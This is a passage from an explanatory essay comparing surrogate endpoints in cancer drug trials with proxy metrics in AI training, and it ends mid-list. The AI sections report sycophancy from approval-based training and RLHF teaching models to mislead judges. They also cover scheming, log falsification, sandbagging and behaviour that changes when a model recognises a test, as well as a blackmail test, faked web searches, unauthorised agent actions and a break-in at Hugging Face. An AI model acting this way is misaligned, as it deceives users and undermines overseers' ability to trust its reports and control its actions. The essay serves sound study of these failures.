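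The FDA approved umbralisib for two kinds of lymphoma in 2021, based on response rates. Concern about deaths arose from a leukaemia trial, UNITY-CLL, in which umbralisib plus an antibody had lengthened progression-free survival. In early 2022 the FDA announced a possible increase in the risk of death. CURE's *Better Data Needed to Approve Future PI3K Inhibitors for Blood Cancers* reports that the company withdrew the drug from sale that April, including for the lymphomas, because the imbalance in deaths was growing. OncLive's *ODAC Unanimously Votes to Recommend Randomized Data for Approval of PI3K Inhibitors* describes the same data more mildly, as failing to show improved survival.

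On 21 April 2022, the FDA's outside cancer advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of PI3K inhibitors should rest on randomised data. Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes for Requiring Randomized Data to Support Future PI3K Inhibitor* attributes the vote to the drugs' side effects, the survival results and the narrow gap between an effective dose and a toxic one. Citeline's *PI3K Inhibitors For Hematology Indications Need Randomized Data, FDA Panel Says* adds that Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, promised flexibility for later drugs with fewer side effects. The makers of idelalisib and duvelisib had already given up their approvals in follicular lymphoma, though both drugs remained approved for leukaemia.

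The advisers returned to duvelisib in September 2022. Five-year results from its main trial, DUO, gave a hazard ratio for death of 1.09 against an older drug, ofatumumab, and 1.06 in the group of patients for whom the FDA had approved it. Awesome Capital's *Secura PI3K inhibitor fails to pass* (2022) reports that the panel voted 8 to 4 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. DUO did not show that duvelisib raises deaths, because it enrolled only 319 people, and even if all of them had died, the 95% confidence interval around 1.09 would run from about 0.88 to 1.36. Many control patients also switched to duvelisib when their cancer progressed, which would have hidden part of any harm or benefit. The panel's doubt is easier to defend on the grounds that duvelisib delayed progression and caused serious side effects, but after five years there was no sign that patients lived longer.

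Melphalan flufenamide, a myeloma drug of a different class, had a similar history. In February 2021 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, a provisional approval that can be based on a surrogate. Five months later the agency warned of a possible increase in deaths in the follow-up trial (Solis-Moreira, 2021, *FDA Issues Safety Alert for Use of Melphalan Flufenamide in Multiple Myeloma*). The FDA withdrew the approval in 2024.

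### The case for progression-free survival

Time without progression can be valuable even if patients don't live longer. In BELLINI, patients on venetoclax went a median of 12.5 months before their symptoms worsened, against 4.3 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.91). Some patients would accept a small added risk of early death for that delay. But the evidence for this benefit comes from asking patients about their symptoms, and a trial can do that instead of inferring the benefit from a blood test.

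A second argument, which Ellenberg also made, is that later treatments blur comparisons of survival. Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data*, note that this matters most in cancers where patients live long after the trial and try several more drugs. A standard formula shows how much. For two equal groups, the number of events needed for 80% power is about

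events = 4(1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln r)²

where r is the hazard ratio the researchers hope to detect. Suppose a drug extends average progression-free survival from 1 year to 1.5, and patients in both groups then live another 4 years on other treatments. The hazard ratio for progression is roughly 1/1.5, or 0.67, which takes about 190 events to detect. For death it is roughly 5/5.5, or 0.91, which takes about 3,500 deaths. The patients gain the same six months in both cases.

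This is a good reason not to demand proof of longer survival from every drug, but it does not explain an excess of deaths. Later treatments that work equally well in both groups make survival in the groups more similar, so they would normally hide harm as well as benefit.

Waiting for survival results also delays useful drugs. Trapani and colleagues cite an analysis in which, for a third of the medicines studied, approval on a surrogate came at least four years before the survival evidence. Kemp and Prasad doubt that surrogates save this much time, because companies may use them to test drugs in earlier, slower-moving disease, where the market is larger. They compare two breast cancer drugs, pertuzumab, which was tested on progression in newly treated patients, and TDM-1, which was tested on survival in previously treated patients. Each took between three and four years from first enrolment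 to results, though two drugs are weak evidence for a general pattern. A stronger objection to early approval is that the survival benefit often never appears. After about four years, later trials had shown longer survival for only 5 of 36 cancer drugs approved on surrogates.

### The FDA's draft guidance

FDA's draft *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (August 2025) says that survival should be the main outcome where feasible. Where it is not, companies should still design every randomised cancer trial to detect harm to survival, and should decide in advance how large an increase in deaths they need to rule out.

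A trial needs to record fewer deaths to rule out harm than to prove a small benefit. In the formula above, r becomes the ratio between the hazard ratio the researchers expect and the one they want to exclude. If a drug has no effect on deaths, a trial needs about 460 deaths to exclude a 30% increase in the death rate. If the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, it needs about 130. BELLINI had recorded 52 deaths when the FDA acted and 114 by the end. The FDA's 2008 rules for diabetes drugs set fixed limits, but the cancer draft leaves each company to propose and justify its own.

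Several recommendations address problems that arose in these trials:

- Companies should count deaths from every cause and keep following patients who stop treatment or start another.
- Early checks for harm should take place after a set number of deaths, not on a set date.
- Trials should limit switching between groups, and avoid unequal groups like BELLINI's unless there is a good reason, because both make survival harder to compare.
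- A good result in a subgroup cannot rescue a trial that failed overall, though a bad one can justify restricting the drug.

If a drug's effect on survival remains very uncertain but the surrogate looks good, the FDA suggests accelerated approval, with full approval to follow once there are enough data. That makes sense only if the company finishes the follow-up trial.

FDA's draft guidance on overall survival is not binding, and FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed it as a draft in mid-2026. *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that companies and patient groups wanted more freedom in choosing outcomes. A commentary in Targeted Oncology's *FDA Draft Guidance Could Change Designs of Future Oncology Clinical Trials* supports the guidance's aim but warns of higher costs and slower trials.

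The FDA's decisions in 2026 were mixed. According to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*, it rejected ivonescimab for patients already treated for a form of lung cancer because the gain in progression-free survival was modest relative to the side effects and there was no statistically significant gain in overall survival. The FDA also doubted whether the results applied to Americans, since 93% of the events behind the main result occurred in China.

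In January 2026, however, the agency proposed accepting an even earlier surrogate for accelerated approval in myeloma (Mishra, 2026, *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval*). The surrogate is the absence of minimal residual disease, meaning that a very sensitive test finds no remaining cancer cells. In BELLINI, 13.4% of patients on venetoclax met this standard, at a threshold of one cancer cell in 100,000, compared with 1.0% on placebo. In the same analysis, the proportion of patients who had died was almost twice as high on venetoclax as on placebo. One trial cannot discredit the new surrogate, which may predict survival well for other drugs, but a test for cancer cells does not measure deaths from infection.

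## AI models trained on approval ratings

A company that tests a cancer drug on progression-free survival uses this surrogate to judge a drug that already exists. Developers of language models also use a surrogate to shape the model, by training it to score highly. The score often reflects how much people approve of the model's answers. People sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them, so the training can make such answers more common.

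### From human ratings to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
3. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. It gives every answer a score, r. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.
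4. The first model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Developers use a reward model because asking a person to judge every answer in step 4 would cost too much. Researchers developed this training method partly to make models do what people intend, so it is a safety measure as well as a way to build a better product. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but the training raises only the score. An answer can therefore score well because of a flaw in the reward model, or because of a weakness that the reward model has copied from the people who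 rated the answers.

### How far a model can optimise a score

To measure how the score and true quality diverge, researchers would need an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised answers against a small model's scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

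The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen answers differ more and more from what the language model would usually write. Gao and colleagues measured this difference as a distance, d, the square root of a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. They found that the gold score followed a simple formula:

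true quality = d(α − βd)

Quality starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The results below use the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Distance d | Number of answers to choose from | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 3.2 | 60,000 | 2.2 |
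| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 10⁴⁴ | 0 |
| 12 | about 10⁶³ | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β, which is 5 in this example. By d = 10 the gain is gone, and at d = 12 the answers are much worse than the original model's. The last three rows are only illustrative, because Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n with no more than 60,000 answers. But a less accurate reward model has a larger β and an earlier peak. If β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, which is the best of about 150 answers.

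In the experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would have missed the decline. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimisation led to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

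Reinforcement learning, the method in step 4, gave a similar curve, with log d in place of d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less steep. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments it improved true quality no more than stopping training early did. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

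#### Newer results

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best attainable quality depends on the number of human comparisons. Their theory gives a maximum gain roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is d², the distance the developers allow. Optimising harder helps until K is about log M. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain, and more optimisation risks making the answers worse. Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. If the formula held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by about 40%.

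The experiments tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The largest gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, and growth in proportion to M or √M fitted the data badly. But a formula with log M instead of √(log M) fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The experiments are good evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact √(log M) formula.

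Other remedies have helped only partly. According to Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein's group found that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. Rafailov's group, they report, found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Neither Gao's group nor Aouad's used human raters, so their results concern only the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. The answers people choose can also differ from the answers they would want if they knew more. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

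### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short computer program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether the model had been trained this way.

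For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from ratings of similar answers, and another with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two models. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two very simple tests. This imitated the judges, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

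| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after training | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

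Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory, but after training they were consistent and included invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. The programs they wrote became harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

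The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. Those models did improve at the task, and their errors misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the proxy caused the problem, not the training algorithm.

The study used small models that are now well out of date, and its judges had limited time. Only ten people judged programs, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Experts with plenty of time might have caught more of the models' mistakes, but much of the feedback developers collect comes from people who spend even less time on each answer.

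The result resembles the Concorde trial, in which zidovudine improved the CD4 count without keeping patients healthier, except that training on approval also made the raters less accurate. A drug that changes a blood marker does not make deaths harder to count, but a developer who checks a trained model by asking more people for their opinion may be misled in the same way as the original raters.

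Automatic detection of the errors also failed. Other researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, which worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. An improved version did little better than chance on the programs in this study. The detector's success on artificial errors was a poor proxy for success on errors that arise in ordinary training.

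### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. The company withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. Most of what is known about the decision comes from two OpenAI statements, a short one followed by the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

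OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the cause more simply as too much attention to short-term feedback.

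Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in several ways.

- Its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.
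- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically report flattery.

OpenAI put the good measurements ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

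An A/B test is normally a randomised trial, but OpenAI's test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A larger test with the same measures would only have shown more precisely how much users liked the update. The pilot study for CAST had a similar problem, because it measured extra heartbeats very well but was far too small to measure the effect on deaths.

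OpenAI published no figures for any of these tests and changed several things in the same update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block future releases over behaviour problems, even if the A/B tests looked good.

#### Documented and alleged harm

OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI wrote that such replies can cause distress and raise concerns about mental health, but neither of its statements identifies anyone who came to harm or compares the health of people who did and did not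 use the update.

The Indian Express article *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases* reports that families have sued companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that long conversations with chatbots contributed to relatives' suicides. The newspaper does not connect these allegations to the April update.

Research on delusions associated with AI is also at an early stage. The paper *Characterizing the spiral* cites a finding by Moore's group that conversations tend to continue when a chatbot endorses a user's delusion. This is a correlation, so the endorsement may keep people talking, but people with stronger delusions may also talk longer and give the chatbot more delusions to endorse.

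### Experiments on flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about what flattery does to people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how common flattery is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

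The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

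The 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives these results for one of the imagined-dispute experiments and the live conversations. Each figure is the estimated difference between the flattering and critical replies on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
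| Would use the model again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more. A developer who used any of these ratings to choose between the two models would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

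How right people felt and how much they wanted to make amends did not clearly change when the reply had a neutral tone or when they believed a human had written it. Labelling advice as coming from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or that person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. Many participants described the flattering model as objective or fair.

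The live experiment has no neutral comparison, because the other model had instructions to treat people's actions as unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so a participant who felt more in the right was not necessarily mistaken. The imagined disputes at least had an outside verdict, though it came from Reddit users.

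The experiments also didn't measure a hard outcome, such as whether participants later apologised or whether the relationship survived. They measured willingness to repair a relationship by combining participants' ratings of three statements, such as "I should apologize for what happened", given straight after reading the reply or finishing the conversation. A stated intention is closer to what matters than a rating of the reply, but it is still a surrogate.

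Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering responses more highly, but they did not train a model on those ratings, so their results don't show how much flattery a model would learn from them. The GPT-4o update is the closest real case, but OpenAI combined the new ratings with other changes to the model.

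## AI safety training judged by safety tests

Developers also train models to avoid dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and usually judge this training by safety tests. A model that misbehaves less often in a test may not behave better in ordinary use, just as suppressing extra heartbeats did not prevent deaths in CAST.

No randomised trial has shown an AI safety measure raising deaths, so the evidence is weaker for AI than for medical treatments. Some safety scores may have improved for reasons other than safer behaviour, and some models misbehaved in use in ways that had not appeared in their safety tests.

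### Training a model not to scheme

A model schemes if it secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to scheme. Nobody can observe a hidden goal directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

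They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

1. The researchers wrote a short set of rules that forbid covert action and deception and tell the model to raise conflicts openly.
2. They gave a model these rules along with various tasks, and kept examples in which it reasoned about the rules and followed them.
3. They trained the model to produce similar reasoning and answers without having the rules in front of it.
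4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the scores came from a second model that could see the rules.

The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 scenarios. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, describes several of them. In one, the model records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it learns that a high score on a quiz would stop its developers from deploying it. After training, the share of runs with a covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

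But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers edited the reasoning to find out whether this mattered. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert actions became more common when such remarks were absent and less common when the researchers inserted them. Because the researchers made these changes themselves, the experiment is good evidence that recognising a test reduces misconduct during it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

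Schoen and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from o3 recognising more of the tests. To see what it would take for this to explain all of it, suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and training changed only how often it recognises one. Its covert-action rate in tests it failed to recognise would still be at least 13%, the overall rate before training. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, it would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests. Nobody knows whether it did, because it could recognise a test without saying so.

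Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because models often misbehave even while reasoning about who might be checking. Late in o3's original training, before any safety training, it falsified the log in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%, so it must have done both in at least half the runs. The anti-scheming training probably made the models behave better, but by an unknown amount.

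OpenAI's standard safety training raises the same difficulty. In the released version of o3, log falsification fell to 0.7% of runs and reasoning about oversight to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped relying on such reasoning or had only stopped writing it down. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide the misconduct. But deliberate underperformance on the quiz rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of runs between the same two versions.

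### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The term means only that the model's words or internal activity distinguish tests from ordinary use, and does not imply consciousness. Evaluation awareness can develop without safety training. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of runs in which the model remarked on being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%.

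Three groups have compared tests with real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Anthropic measured internal activity in its Claude models (cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues). The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied six models (reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

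| Model and measure | In tests | In real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, asked whether a finished conversation came from a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.02% |
| Claude, internal activity that suggests recognition | 16% and 26% | under 1% |
| Six OpenAI models, reasoning that mentions a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |

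The first row shows that tests are easy to identify, mainly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 made this judgement after the task, so the row does not show that the model was reasoning about whether it was being tested while it worked.

How often a model mentions being tested is a poor proxy for how well it can recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a researcher who counted only mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more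 capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In some attempts, the model wrongly assumed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, so it presumably treated the warning as one of them. Those attempts succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% when the model identified the purpose correctly. The real cases matched the test only roughly. The attempts in which the model identified the purpose may also have differed in other ways, as patients who reached a blood sugar target differed from those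 who missed it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) cites these results as a reason to expect errors in either direction.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of the more dangerous error. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If the model's recognising the test lowers the measured rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. Running the same test thousands more times would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

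### What safety scores leave out

Even a test that no model could recognise would cover only some kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (81%) test only known risks, using triggers the designers chose in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, and only two look for unforeseen behaviour. About 68% of the benchmarks use a single exchange with the model. In a November 2026 paper described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests may miss how models behave as a conversation develops. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard their counts as approximate.

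They also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A failure rate also ignores how often people make the request in question, so Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two:

failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries in a public collection, and sexual content 5.93%. The review's formula combines these figures to give about one failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The review's table gives a lower rate for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The formula leaves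 out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sexual content.

Tests that deliberately provoke misconduct have the opposite problem, because readers may mistake a rare event for a common one. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test in which Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. One model threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. They reasonably defend such tests as a way to show what a model may do under particular conditions, but the rate of blackmail in the test does not show how often it would happen in use. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute also criticised many scheming tests for lacking control conditions, without which it is hard to tell what caused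 the behaviour.

An older criticism is that a safety score may rise only because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the capabilities of 26 chat models using 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. They checked whether the models that scored highly also ranked highly on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and they counted anything below 0.4 as low. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, two common measures of how well answers match human preferences. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench was much like another capability test.

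Those models are now obsolete, and the figures may not hold for current ones. A benchmark can still be useful despite the correlation, since more capable models may cause fewer accidents. But malicious users can also do more harm with them. A developer who reports a higher safety score should therefore show that it exceeds what the model's general capability would predict.

### AI systems that raise safety scores

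Safety tests now also guide research done by AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time in small models. They proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

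The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, while an ordinary average gives 0.57, so an agent gained little by neglecting one benchmark. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

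Agents had about 150 scored attempts at each fault. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement error above the true value by luck alone. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The best methods also reduced almost all the faults when tested with Petri, a tool that stages adversarial conversations with a model, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

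This is good evidence that the models' behaviour changed beyond the tests the agents were optimising. It is like finding that a drug also improves a blood marker its makers weren't targeting, which is reassuring but leaves patients' outcomes unmeasured. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as "only proxies for deployment misalignment". They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody tested.

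According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs for up to two days. The comparison therefore reflects the value of repeated attempts at least as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

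In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment used Petri as both the target and the final measure, so its result is weaker evidence than the main study's results on hidden benchmarks.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 was among the methods that the study reports as successful. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even honest automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. They are mainly concerned with research that has no clear measure of success, and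 Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. Such benchmarks make it easier to tell whether a score has improved, but any error in them would still affect the agents' work.

### Test results and incidents in 2026

Williams and colleagues compared test results from OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, with how the models behaved after release. These tests reuse conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. The researchers looked at kinds of forbidden content, such as sexual material, that became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use. The tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

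The 54% is imprecise because nine kinds of content and a handful of releases allow at most a few dozen comparisons. The system-card tests are also useful for a purpose other than predicting how often a model will fail, which is to show how it handles difficult requests. But someone who took a better score to mean fewer failures in use would often have been wrong.

Real use also reveals faults that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, a small deception that few users would notice. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model. The behaviour occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses.

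A more serious case involved an OpenAI model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use the model took kinds of unauthorised action that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. Earlier models tended to give up when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying, so tests designed for shorter tasks predicted its behaviour poorly. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added safeguards before restoring limited use. It reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks, but gives no rates of misconduct before and after the changes.

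Testing a capable AI agent can cause the kind of harm the test is supposed to help prevent, whereas measuring a patient's cholesterol carries almost no risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard reports that the agents had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it.

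These incidents show that the tests missed important behaviour, but not that safety training made the models more dangerous. Companies disclose incidents without saying how many comparable tasks went well, so nobody can calculate an incident rate to compare with a test score. There is also no comparison group, because OpenAI did not give similar users the same models without safety training.

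## Why a better proxy can mean a worse outcome

The medical trials showed that some treatments raised deaths, but they rarely showed why. With AI it is closer to the reverse, since researchers can often explain how a score went wrong but have not counted the harm that followed. The explanations fall into six kinds:

- The marker was not a cause of the outcome, so improving it did nothing for patients.
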